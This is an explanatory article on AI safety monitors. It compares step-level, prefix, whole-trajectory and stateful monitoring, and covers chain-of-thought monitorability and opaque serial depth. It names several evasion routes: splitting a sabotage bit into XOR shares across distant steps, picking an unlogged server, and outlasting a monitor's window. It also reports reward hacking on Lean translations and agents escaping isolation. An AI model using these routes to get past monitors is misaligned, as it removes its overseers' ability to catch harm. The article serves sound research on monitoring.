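# Monitors that inspect one step at a time versus computation that skips steps

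## What does a monitor that reads one step at a time see?

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that checks another AI system's work and flags or blocks whatever looks harmful. Many monitors score one paragraph of reasoning or one command at a time. This is a sensible way to catch harm contained in a single paragraph or command, but it is much less clearly suited to catching harm that comes from how two distant parts of the work fit together. A language model can connect those parts without writing the connection down.

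*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes monitors as the main oversight of the AI agents that companies run internally. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke out of their isolation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026), OpenAI's monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI was not running them on those evaluations. The usual monitor is a language model. It reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

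### Tokens, agents and trajectories

A large language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, chunks the size of a short word or part of a long one. It writes one token at a time, and each becomes part of the input for the next. Many models write a *chain of thought* (CoT) before they answer. These are working notes in ordinary language, often much longer than the answer. Since people can read the notes, a monitor can search them for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommends investing in this kind of monitoring and warns that the opportunity may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitoring the CoT works better than monitoring actions alone in practical settings.

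An *agent* is a model running in a loop. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes the loop this way: the agent observes the current state of its environment, reasons, and takes an action that shapes what it observes next. Many of these actions are *tool calls*, which are structured requests to run a command, open a file or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input as text.

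A *trajectory* is the full ordered record of one task, including tool results. *SuffiCE* (2026), a paper on shortening the records of long-running agents, writes it as τ = (x, s₁, a₁, s₂, …, aₙ, R), where x is the task, sₜ is what the agent observes before its t-th action, aₜ is that action, and R is the final score. The agent picks each action from a working context H, which starts with the instructions and the task. Each step adds the latest action and the observation that follows it, so Hₜ₊₁ = [Hₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁]. An agent choosing its fortieth action therefore has the previous thirty-nine in its context, unless the software has trimmed the context to fit. A monitor that reads only the fortieth action has far less information than the agent had.

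Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a *hidden state* for it, a vector that often runs to thousands of numbers. A hidden state can hold much more than the token the model finally picks, such as a half-finished calculation or a plan for the next sentence. Most monitors read only the text, so they see only the chosen tokens. The exceptions are activation probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as their input. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such probes as the lowest level of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and finally human responders.

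The model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it writes a new one. At each attention layer, it computes two vectors for every token, a *key* and a *value*. It then computes a *query* for the newest token, compares that query with every earlier key, and averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match best. The keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them. A token in step 40 can draw on a token in step 3 as directly as on its neighbour, even if nothing in steps 4 to 39 mentions the earlier token.

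### Where one step ends and the next begins

A *step* is one unit of a model's work as the monitor divides it, which may be a sentence or paragraph of reasoning, a tool call, or an action. The monitor's designer chooses the unit, so the same trace can be split into two hundred sentences, forty paragraphs or five actions. In *SuffiCE*, an action may include both the reasoning and the command that follows it, so one action can contain pages of reasoning.

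How a monitor divides text into steps determines which connections fall within a step and which fall between steps. Suppose a model writes a paragraph in which it notes that a file is confidential and then decides to quote from it in a message to a client. A monitor that reads one paragraph at a time can connect these two facts even if it has no memory, but one that reads one sentence at a time sees them in separate steps, neither of which is alarming on its own.

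Commands raise the same problem. An agent can write a script in one tool call and run it in the next, and the second call may contain only a file name. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that automatically screens the actions of the company's coding agent. By rule, the classifier checks the script's contents when the agent tries to run it, and it treats a chain of joined commands as one action. These rules in effect count related actions as one step where separating them would hide the danger, but they help only with connections that somebody anticipated.

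The connected steps can also be further apart. Suppose an agent is doing office work. At step 3 it reads a confidential file, at step 12 it writes a summary of what it has read, and at step 30 it emails the summary to an address outside the company. The agent does each of these things every day, and the monitor would see the file and the outside address in the same step only if thirty steps were merged into one.

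### When a monitor runs and how much it reads

People often call a monitor "step-level" without distinguishing two choices. One is when the monitor runs, whether before each action, after each paragraph, or once at the end. The other is how much of the record it reads each time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates these choices in its notation. One function defines what each participant can read, and the monitor can read the entire trace so far. A separate set lists the monitor's decision points. At each point, the monitor computes a score, and if the score reaches a threshold, the trajectory ends before the pending action executes.

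Four kinds of monitor follow from the two choices.

| Kind of monitor | When it runs | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | At every step | That step and nothing else |
| Prefix | At every step | That step and all earlier ones |
| Whole-trajectory | Once, at the end | The complete record |
| Stateful | At every step or request | The new step and a bounded memory of earlier evidence, possibly from other sessions or users |

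In the office example, a single-step monitor reads three inputs separately. The first is a request to open a confidential file, which is routine for agents. The second is a summary, which may no longer contain the word "confidential". The third is an email containing a summary. None of these inputs shows that the summary came from the confidential file, so even a more capable model given the same inputs could not reliably identify the source.

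A prefix monitor can read the file, the summary and the outside address together at step 30, before the email is sent. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of agents' failures from the record so far, compares prefix monitoring to a cockpit alarm and analysis after the fact to an aircraft's black box. A whole-trajectory monitor is closer to the black box. It also reads what happened after step 30, which may make the email's purpose much clearer, but the email has already been sent. The delay before review varies. IT Brief UK described a version of OpenAI's monitoring for internal coding agents that reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of completion.

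At step 30, a stateful monitor can connect the current step to a confidential file the agent opened earlier if its memory still holds a note about the file. If something more recent has replaced that note, it can't make the connection any better than a single-step monitor can. A stateful monitor has an advantage over a prefix monitor when the work spans several sessions. If the agent reads the file on Monday and a fresh session sends the summary on Tuesday, a prefix monitor that starts over with each session never has both steps. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that, for each new request, retrieves information from other users' and other agents' contexts to judge whether the request belongs to a larger scheme. The monitor in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) keeps its memory within one task. It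 updates a structured representation of the trajectory after the agent has reasoned about an action and before the action runs, and uses deterministic algorithms to check it for drift.

Having the evidence in the input is of course no guarantee that a monitor connects it. Prefix and whole-trajectory monitors can overlook things too.

### A monitor that runs at every step and reads all the earlier ones

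The two choices are easy to confuse. The Reasoning Safety Monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a prefix monitor, because its input contains the original problem and every preceding step as well as the current one. It can look like a single-step monitor because its instructions are to judge only the current step. It splits the model's reasoning at every blank line or after 512 tokens, whichever comes first, and judges each piece as the model produces it.

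The monitor also reads the earlier steps because one of the six faults it looks for is drift away from the goal, which Wang and colleagues argue nobody can identify from the current step alone. For example, a remark about the year someone patented the paper clip is sound on its own but is a fault in the middle of a sum about how many clips a girl sold in April and May. The other faults are misreading the problem, invalid logic, miscalculation, going round in circles, and jumping to a conclusion with no reasoning behind it. For each step, the monitor, an off-the-shelf language model with a long prompt, returns a yes or no, the type of fault, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty passage and a short explanation. A yes stops the monitored model from generating further. The prompt also forbids flagging guesses and open questions, since a model thinking aloud produces many of both.

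To test the monitor, Wang and colleagues drew 600 faulty chains of thought from two ordinary datasets and four kinds of attack on reasoning models. Three PhD students had marked the first bad step in each. The monitor found that exact step in 92% of chains. It wrongly flagged 2.07% of correct chains from one benchmark and 5.75% from another. Running live on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, it cut the success rate of BadChain, an attack that plants corrupted examples in the prompt, from 89% to 0.5%.

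These results don't show how much the earlier steps contribute, because Wang and colleagues varied the prompt and the model in their ablations but not the amount of history. PIGuard, a rival method that judged each step alone, located only 4.67% of the faults, but it isn't a fair test of single-step monitoring. Its developers trained it to spot malicious instructions smuggled into prompts, and it would probably do badly at finding arithmetic slips however much it read. Another rival, a fact-checking prompt for GPT-4o, received the question and all the steps so far. It located 53.5% of the faults and flagged more than 84% of correct chains on both benchmarks. With the history unchanged, removing the list of fault types from the prompt cut accuracy from 92% to about 59% for Gemini-3-Flash, but by less than two points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

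The monitor is also narrower than its name suggests, because it checks only whether reasoning is sound, and sound reasoning can lead to a harmful act. The agent that emails the confidential summary, for example, could do so without making a logical error. The method also needs the raw chain of thought as the model writes it, so it can't be used with services that return only a summary.

### Why developers like to check every step

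Two numbers describe how well a monitor does. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless because it also flags every harmless case, so each number means little without the other.

Anthropic's two-stage check on its coding agent raises fewer false alarms than its first stage alone, but misses more unwanted actions. The first stage is a fast filter that answers yes or no to each risky action. It wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted. The second stage reasons at length about the flagged actions. This lowers the false positive rate to 0.4%, but the full system misses 17% of the 52. The full system also misses 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts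 to leak data.

These false positive rates are per action, whereas those of Wang and colleagues are per chain, so the chance of a false positive grows over a long task. If errors were independent, an agent taking 200 checked actions at 0.4% would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). With the first filter alone, the chance would pass 80% after 20 actions. To reduce the effect, Anthropic tells the agent why an action was blocked, and the agent usually finds another route. A human is called in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

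The main advantage of a monitor that runs at every step is that it can stop an action before it happens. Asking a person to approve each action instead works poorly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment by the company, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, but the gap is large. Their catch rate also fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed level.

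This check is another prefix monitor, with parts of the record removed. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose to keep the agent from arguing its way past the check, and everything that tools return to keep hostile text in a web page from reaching it. Adding the removed material back in lowered performance on Anthropic's tests of overreach. But without tool output, the check loses evidence of where information came from. In the office example, it would have the command that opened the file and the outgoing email, but not the file's contents to compare with the email. It might well block the email anyway, because the user never named the recipient.

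A single-step monitor also uses less compute because it reads less text. If a task has 100 steps of equal length, the monitor reads 100 steps' worth of text. A prefix monitor that rereads from the beginning at every step reads 1 + 2 + … + 100, or 5,050 steps' worth. Ferrao and Kumar cite an OpenAI estimate that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. A check that runs before an action also delays that action.

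However, the server can avoid much of the repeated reading with *prefix caching*, which also speeds up the agent. The server keeps the computed state of the transcript between checks and processes only the new tokens. Ferrao and Kumar trained two small monitors that return a probability of harm directly, without written reasoning. Caching cut the time needed to check every action by a factor of 3.7 for the larger monitor and 1.9 for the smaller one. Even without caching, the smaller one took 48 milliseconds to score a median trajectory from their benchmark, where trajectories averaged over 12,000 tokens.

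## When is it enough to judge each step separately?

Judging each step separately can be enough if harm is *local*, meaning that every harmful trajectory contains a step that would make any trajectory harmful. Deleting a company's only backup is probably such a step. A monitor with no memory could in principle catch all local harm, because it would only have to recognise these steps.

If harm isn't local, every single-step monitor makes mistakes, however capable it is. Suppose a harmful trajectory has no step that is harmful by itself, so each of its steps also occurs in some harmless trajectory. If the monitor flags one of these steps, it also flags a harmless trajectory, and if it flags none of them, it misses the harmful one. (This argument doesn't apply to a monitor that adds up scores from step to step, because its running total is a memory.) In the office example, a single-step monitor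 could stop the leak by blocking every email to an outside address, but it would also block a lot of ordinary work. The number of false alarms depends on how often harmless work includes the blocked step. Few coding agents ever need to switch off an audit log, so a monitor could flag that step every time and raise hardly any false alarms, even though the step is sometimes legitimate.

How the steps depend on each other is a separate question. Dependence is *local* if each step, given the one before it, is independent of all earlier steps:

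I(Sₜ ; S₁, …, Sₜ₋₂ | Sₜ₋₁) = 0 for every t.

Here Sₜ is step t, and I(A ; B | C) is *conditional mutual information*, the average number of bits you learn about A from B when you already know C. A sequence with this property is a Markov chain.

Some theories of reasoning assume that each step depends only on the one before it. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) models each reasoning step as a state and uses a table of probabilities to get from one state to the next. It shows that worked examples help most when the same table governs every step, since an example with T steps then provides T observations of a single rule. The assumption is reasonable there because the states are abstractions of the task, such as the running value in a calculation. It is much less plausible for the text that a transformer writes, because attention can reach any earlier token. Counting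 the whole context so far as part of each step would make the assumption true by definition, but a monitor that read one such step would then be reading the whole context.

### Why neither property implies the other

A monitor can sometimes recognize a harmful step on its own, even when that step depends on a much earlier one. Suppose an agent reads a random 128-bit access key at step 2, does unrelated work for a while, and posts the key on a public web page at step 30. If step 29 contains nothing about the key, step 30 contains 128 bits from step 2 that step 29 lacks. But a monitor needs only step 30 to catch the leak, because agents should never post access keys in public.

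Harm can also depend on many steps together even when each step depends only on the one before it. Suppose a support agent looks up customer records one page per step, starting at whichever page it needs. After each page, it either stops or fetches the next one, with a probability that doesn't depend on how many pages it has fetched. If it has just fetched page 416, the earlier pages don't affect whether it fetches page 417. The company considers a few pages normal and more than 50 in one task a data breach. A monitor that sees only one step can't detect the breach, because page 417 could be the first page of the task or the fifty-first.

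Measuring how strongly steps depend on distant ones therefore doesn't settle whether a single-step monitor is enough. But if dependence is local, as in a Markov chain, information about step 2 can reach step 30 only by passing through every step in between, so I(S₂ ; S₃₀) ≤ I(S₂ ; Sₜ) for each t from 3 to 29 (the *data processing inequality*). If the access key turns up at step 30 of such a chain, each of the 27 steps in between must have contained it in some form, and the monitor has had 27 chances to detect it. Without local dependence, those steps may contain no trace of the key.

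### A secret split between two steps

Cryptographers have a standard way to split a secret into two parts so that neither part on its own carries any information about it. Suppose a monitor wants to find out a bit s, which is 1 if the agent is going to sabotage the code it is writing and 0 if it isn't, with both equally likely. At step 2 the agent writes a random bit a. At step 7 it writes b = a XOR s, which is 0 if a and s are equal and 1 if they differ. The agent could encode each bit by choosing between two synonyms.

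| s | a (step 2) | b (step 7) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Of the two rows with a = 0, one has s = 0 and the other has s = 1. The same is true of the rows with a = 1, with b = 0 and with b = 1. Someone who has only one of the two bits is therefore exactly as uncertain about s as before. In terms of entropy H, which measures uncertainty in bits:

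I(s ; a) = H(s) − H(s | a) = 1 − 1 = 0

I(s ; b) = H(s) − H(s | b) = 1 − 1 = 0

I(s ; a, b) = H(s) − H(s | a, b) = 1 − 0 = 1

A smarter monitor wouldn't help, because neither step contains anything for it to find. Only experiments can show whether models can carry out such a scheme in practice.

The zeros apply to each verdict taken separately. Together, the alarms keep a small record of earlier steps, which can reveal something about s. Suppose the monitor flags every 1. When s = 1, the two bits differ, so it always raises an alarm. When s = 0, it raises an alarm half the time. That is 100% recall with a 50% false positive rate, which is bad but better than chance. The agent can remove most of this advantage by splitting s into more shares. With eight shares (seven random bits, and an eighth chosen so that the XOR of all eight is s), the same monitor flags every harmful trajectory and 99.2%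 of the harmless ones.

A monitor that reads the last k steps can recover s if k is large enough. A window of six steps can hold the shares from both step 2 and step 7. With a window of five, the monitor reads steps 2 to 6 and then steps 3 to 7, and neither window contains both shares. Shares at steps i and j need a window of at least j − i + 1 steps, so an agent can get past any fixed window by delaying the second share long enough.

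The split also hides the link between a and b from a correlation test. Even across thousands of these trajectories, the test will find nothing, since all four combinations of a and b are equally common. If s never appears in the record, even the formula for local dependence gives zero. Intervening does reveal the link, because changing a while holding s fixed flips b every time. This is a good reason to measure cross-step dependence by changing or blocking steps instead of looking for correlations.

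### How much the reasoning can tell a monitor

The same arithmetic limits what a monitor can learn from a whole chain of thought. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought, O for the model's final output and Y for the attribute that the monitor looks for, such as whether a piece of code cheats its tests. They assume that Y depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt. A *prompt-only monitor* predicts Y from X, a *CoT monitor* predicts it from X and Z, and an *output monitor* predicts it from X and O. The *uplift* δ is the accuracy of the best possible CoT monitor minus the accuracy of the best possible prompt-only monitor. They prove that

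0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y ; Z | X)),

with information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the reasoning carries no information about Y beyond what is in the prompt, reading it gains nothing.

The proof doesn't require Z to be the whole chain, so Z can be a single step. In the two-share example, with s as the attribute Y, both I(Y ; S₂ | X) and I(Y ; S₇ | X) are zero. The best possible monitor has 50% accuracy if it sees only one of these steps and 100% if it sees the whole chain.

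Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy on a yes-or-no attribute. If the prompt leaves yes and no equally likely, the monitor needs at least 0.119 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. A vague hint is enough to beat chance, but reliable monitoring needs reasoning that almost determines the answer. But accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. If one trajectory in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. The uplift from reading the reasoning then can't exceed 0.1 percentage points, even if the reasoning reveals every harmful case.

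It would be convenient to check only whether the reasoning has anything to do with the output, because one can estimate I(Z ; O | X) without deciding in advance what to look for. Anwar and colleagues even use an estimate of it as a training reward. Mutual information is symmetric, so the order of Z and O makes no difference, and they show that

I(O ; Z | X) = I(Y ; Z | X) + I(O ; Z | Y, X).

The link between reasoning and output thus splits into information about the attribute and information about the rest of the output. This follows from the chain rule for mutual information, since Z adds nothing about Y once X and O are known. If the total is zero, the part about the attribute is zero too, so some link is necessary for uplift. It isn't sufficient, because all of the information may be about the rest of the output. For example, a chain of thought might determine which programming language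 and variable names the model will use, making the output far more predictable, but contain no information about whether the model will plant a backdoor. A link also doesn't prove that the model needed its reasoning, because a justification for an answer that was already fixed creates a link too.

All of this describes an ideal monitor, one that knows exactly how likely each output is after a given chain of thought and exactly how to judge each output. For a practical monitor, the loss in accuracy is at most √(2ε), where ε is no larger than the sum of two errors:

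- The *information gap* measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning.
- The *elicitation error* measures how badly the monitor would judge the output even if it had the output in front of it.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be a larger problem than the information gap with current models. In many known failures, a misleading justification distracts the monitor or an injected instruction hijacks it. The information gap would matter more if a model reasoned in a private code. Using a copy of the model as its monitor would close that gap, because the copy predicts outputs exactly as the original does, but the elicitation error would remain.

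One of their experiments shows how far a practical monitor can fall short. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and rewarded it whenever the translation compiled. By the end, 85% of its outputs were cheats that compiled but didn't preserve the original meaning. A monitor that ignored the reasoning and always answered "cheating" would have been right 85% of the time. The actual monitor, another Qwen model of the same size that read the problem and the reasoning, was right 16% of the time, so it caught at most about a fifth of the cheats.

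When Anwar and colleagues rewarded faithful translations instead, the same monitor was right 79% of the time, yet the estimated mutual information between reasoning and output was 0.019 in both cases. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate is only a lower bound, there were two training runs per condition, and a lenient monitor scores well on a model that rarely cheats. But it suggests that developers can't infer a monitor's performance from the strength of the link between reasoning and output.

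The framework requires Y to be a property of the output. Anwar and colleagues are unsure whether it also applies when the monitor looks for a property of the computation itself, such as whether the model has inferred that it is being tested.

### What a monitor with limited memory can enforce

Computer scientists were studying monitors that halt a running program long before language-model agents existed. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterised the rules that such a monitor can enforce if it watches each step and terminates the program when it is about to break a rule. Basin et al. (2012), who refined the theory, summarise the requirements as two conditions. The sequence of actions must be enough to decide whether the program has complied, and no acceptable sequence may begin with an unacceptable one. Rules that meet both conditions are *safety properties*.

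Schneider represents these rules as *security automata*. An automaton has a set of states, and each step the program is about to take moves it from one state to the next. If the current state has no transition for that step, the monitor halts the program. Schneider's example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file, needs two states. The automaton starts in "no file read", which permits every step. Reading a file moves it permanently to "file read", which permits everything except sending.

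This automaton would stop the leak in the office example with a single bit of memory, but it would also stop the agent from sending any email once it had opened a file. It works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system. The theory also assumes that the monitor recognises each event without error. A language model reading free text makes mistakes, so real monitors will do worse than these results allow.

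A monitor can't check some rules, however much it stores. Schneider's main example is a ban on information flow. Whether information flowed from x to y in one run depends partly on what y would have been in other runs, and the monitor has only the one run. The two-share example illustrates this if s is now a stored secret that the agent is leaking to an outsider. A monitor without access to s can't distinguish the two shares from two meaningless random bits, even with the complete record. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule that they can check, such as no sending after reading, which also forbids some harmless runs.

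A monitor that can only halt a program also can't guarantee that something will eventually happen. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver.

Some enforceable rules need more memory than others. In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) ranks monitors by what they remember of the past. A monitor with one state ranks lowest because it treats a step the same way whatever came before, and a monitor that keeps the full history ranks highest. Fong proves that monitors making strictly finer distinctions between histories can enforce strictly more rules.

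| What the monitor retains | A rule it can enforce | A rule it can't enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never post an access key | No sending after reading a file |
| The last k steps, including the current one | No sending within k − 1 steps of reading a file | No sending at any time after reading a file |
| The set of past events, without their order | No sending at any time after reading a file | Only the sequences abcd and badc |
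| One of a fixed number of states | Fetch at most 50 pages | x must always equal the sum of its earlier values |
| The full history | x must always equal the sum of its earlier values | No information may flow from x to y |

Increasing k never fixes the problem with windows. In formal language theory, the rules that a window of k steps can check are called *strictly k-local*. A sequence obeys such a rule if every stretch of k consecutive steps in it is on a list of permitted stretches. With k = 1, this is a list of permitted steps, which is the case of local harm again. If two permitted sequences share a stretch of k − 1 steps, joining the beginning of one to the end of the other at that stretch always gives another permitted sequence, because no window is long enough to include steps from both sides of the stretch.

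Let the shared stretch be k − 1 steps of routine work. The rule against sending after reading permits an agent to read a file and then do this work, or to do this work and then send a message. A window monitor that permits both must also permit reading the file, doing the work and then sending the message, which the rule forbids. A monitor can therefore enforce the rule by storing one bit that records whether the agent has read a file, but not by inspecting a window of 1,000 steps.

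Fong mainly studies monitors that record which events have occurred but not their order. Suppose a rule permits only abcd, badc and the beginnings of these two sequences. The monitor has the same record, {a, b}, after ab and after ba. It has to permit c next to allow abcd and d next to allow badc, so it also permits abdc, which breaks the rule.

Yet monitors of this kind can enforce several rules that organisations want. One is the Chinese Wall policy, which bars a consultant who has seen one company's data from seeing a competitor's. Another sorts programs into classes by what they have done so far. For example, a program that opens a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files. Fong points out that the ranking depends on what counts as an event. If every event includes a time stamp, the monitor can work out the order from the set of events, so it can enforce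 everything that a monitor with the full history can.

Schneider didn't expect finite memory to matter much, because the rules that real systems enforced needed only modest storage. That seems right when somebody can write down the dangerous combination in advance, as with reading and sending. His expectation is less reassuring when the monitor can't tell which details will matter later. Suppose an agent writes 100 random bits early in a task, and much later names one of them and gives its XOR with s. A monitor that must always recover s has to store all 100 bits. With less storage, it would be unable to distinguish some pair of histories, and the agent might name a bit on which they differ. The agent doesn't have to choose what to remember, because its KV cache covers everything still in its context.

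## How can a model use an earlier step without writing the connection down?

Attention lets a model use step 3 at step 40 without mentioning it in between, so distance hardly limits such connections. But the architecture limits how many results a model can build on top of one another before it has to write something down.

### From step 3 to step 40

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers. At step 3 it reads a configuration file that includes the line "host delta: audit logging off". It then works on other things until step 40, when it has to run a script on one of five interchangeable servers. It picks delta because nobody will have a record of what the script did. A monitor that inspects only step 40 gets an ordinary command with a server name in it.

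To follow the connection through the model, write hₜˡ for the hidden state of token t after layer l. The starting state hₜ⁰ is the token's *embedding*, a learned vector that represents the token before the model has looked at its context. At each layer, the model multiplies every token's previous state by three learned matrices to get a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. It then computes

αₜᵢ = exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

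oₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ vᵢ

where i and j run over all tokens up to and including t, and d is the length of the key vectors. The weights αₜᵢ add up to 1. The model passes oₜ through another learned matrix and adds the result to the token's hidden state, and a small network then transforms each token's state separately. Real layers run many of these attention computations side by side. Some models restrict part of their layers to nearby tokens to save work, but keep other layers that reach the whole context.

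In a model with 60 layers, the path from the configuration file to the command might look like this (the layer numbers are invented):

1. At step 3, the state of the token "off" starts as an embedding and contains nothing about servers.
2. At layer 5, "off" attends to "delta" and "audit logging". Its state now represents the fact that delta keeps no audit log.
3. At layer 20, the model computes a key and a value from this richer state. The software stores both in the KV cache.
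4. At step 40, the model has written its command as far as the word "host". At layer 20, the query for "host" matches the stored key for "off", and the stored value adds the fact about delta to the state of "host".
5. Layers 21 to 60 use this fact to score the possible next tokens. The token "delta" gets the highest score, and the model writes it.

The model made the connection with one read from the cache and a few layers of processing, and the only sign of it in the text is the name of a server.

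The model can also use an indirect path. At layer 10, it can copy the fact about delta into its activations at a comma in step 20, and at layer 11 or above, it can copy the fact from there to the word "host" in step 40. The comma still looks like any other comma in the text. Blocking attention from step 40 to step 3 would therefore not necessarily break the connection.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

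Each such read moves information up one layer, because the state hₜˡ depends only on the states of tokens up to t at layer l − 1. If the model works out a result at layer 40 while processing one token, that result is available to later tokens only from layer 41 upwards, which leaves 20 of the model's 60 layers to use it. No chain of dependent results can be more than 60 layers long, however many tokens the model processes.

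Writing a token gets around this limit. The top layer's output determines the probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token, and its embedding enters the model at layer 1. The model then has another 60 layers to build on the information in that token. But a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, far less than the hidden state that produced it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* bases its main argument for monitoring on this limit. If a task needs a long enough series of dependent steps, a transformer must use its written reasoning as working memory, so some of the reasoning must be in the text. A second premise is that people can usually understand this text, because models learned from human writing and tend to use words as humans do. The paper distinguishes this *necessity* to think out loud from a *propensity* to write out reasoning the model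 could have done silently. The propensity also helps monitors, but future training could remove it.

The paper describes limits to its argument. A model might write words with a private meaning that readers don't know. It might write down the harmless part of a hard problem and keep the incriminating part in its hidden states. Some dangerous actions also may not need much reasoning.

That last possibility matters most for connections between distant steps. Choosing delta takes one remembered fact and one comparison, which is very little computation for a 60-layer model. Writing the second share of a split secret also takes very little, since b = a XOR s is a single operation. The layer limit makes it hard to work out a complicated plan without writing, but it does little to prevent simple connections, even across thousands of steps.

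### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how much a model can do between written tokens, because designers disagree on what a layer is. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, borrow a better measure from complexity theory. They treat the model as a *circuit*, a network of simple operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The length of a path is the number of gates on it, and the depth of a function f is

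Depth(f) = min over C of (max over paths p in C of length(p)),

where C ranges over circuits that compute f and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the model's parameters. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which would make any function look shallow. Operations that can run in parallel add nothing to the longest path, so the measure captures only serial work.

The user then marks some points in the computation as interpretable. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. *Opaque serial depth* is the largest depth needed to get from interpretable points to the next one:

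Opaque serial depth = max over interpretable points u of Depth(fᵤ),

where fᵤ computes u from the interpretable points before it.

A sum of n numbers needs a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Most of a transformer's work is such sums. Each layer sums over the D entries of its vectors and the T tokens in the context, so it contributes a depth of order log D + log T. The total for L layers is of order L(log D + log T). Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the exact depths for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand.

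| Model | Depth with T tokens of context | Depth at maximum context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the context of the largest model adds only 20 to its depth. All these figures are upper bounds, because each comes from one circuit and finding the shallowest circuit is intractable. An automatic calculator by the same researchers gives figures about 28% higher, but takes seconds instead of hours.

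Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer whose attention covers the whole context:

Depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17).

With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the context adds 60, doubling the width adds 240, and doubling the number of layers adds 4,920. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the ones for Gemma.

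By this measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. Longer written reasoning doesn't increase this depth, because whatever the model reads back as text starts again at layer 1. The same is true of text summaries of old context, plain-text memory files and messages to other agents. Recurrent models and some ways of sharing the cache between layers can avoid this limit.

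Opaque serial depth depends on what counts as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues count ordinary tokens as interpretable if the model learned their meanings from human-understandable data, even if later training has garbled the text. They do this so that a developer can calculate the depth before training begins. Under this definition, a model can have low opaque serial depth even if its notes are unreadable. They recommend measuring monitorability separately.

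Theory gives some reason to think that complicated scheming needs depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve certain planning problems in which each decision affects the next. But that result concerns problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't establish which plans a model with a depth of 11,662 can or can't make without writing them down.

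### The cache doesn't hold a separate secret

It is tempting to imagine the KV cache as a private notebook in which a model keeps a plan while it writes harmless text. An ordinary transformer has no such notebook. Every key and value is a fixed function of the model's weights and the tokens up to that point. If K is the cache, x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens and θ is the weights, then

K = g(x₁, …, xₜ ; θ), so H(K | x₁, …, xₜ, θ) = 0.

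Anyone with the weights and the full text can rebuild the cache, apart from small rounding differences. The model also can't make a hidden random choice at step 2 and use it later, because the only randomness in this setting is in the choice of tokens, and the chosen tokens are in the text.

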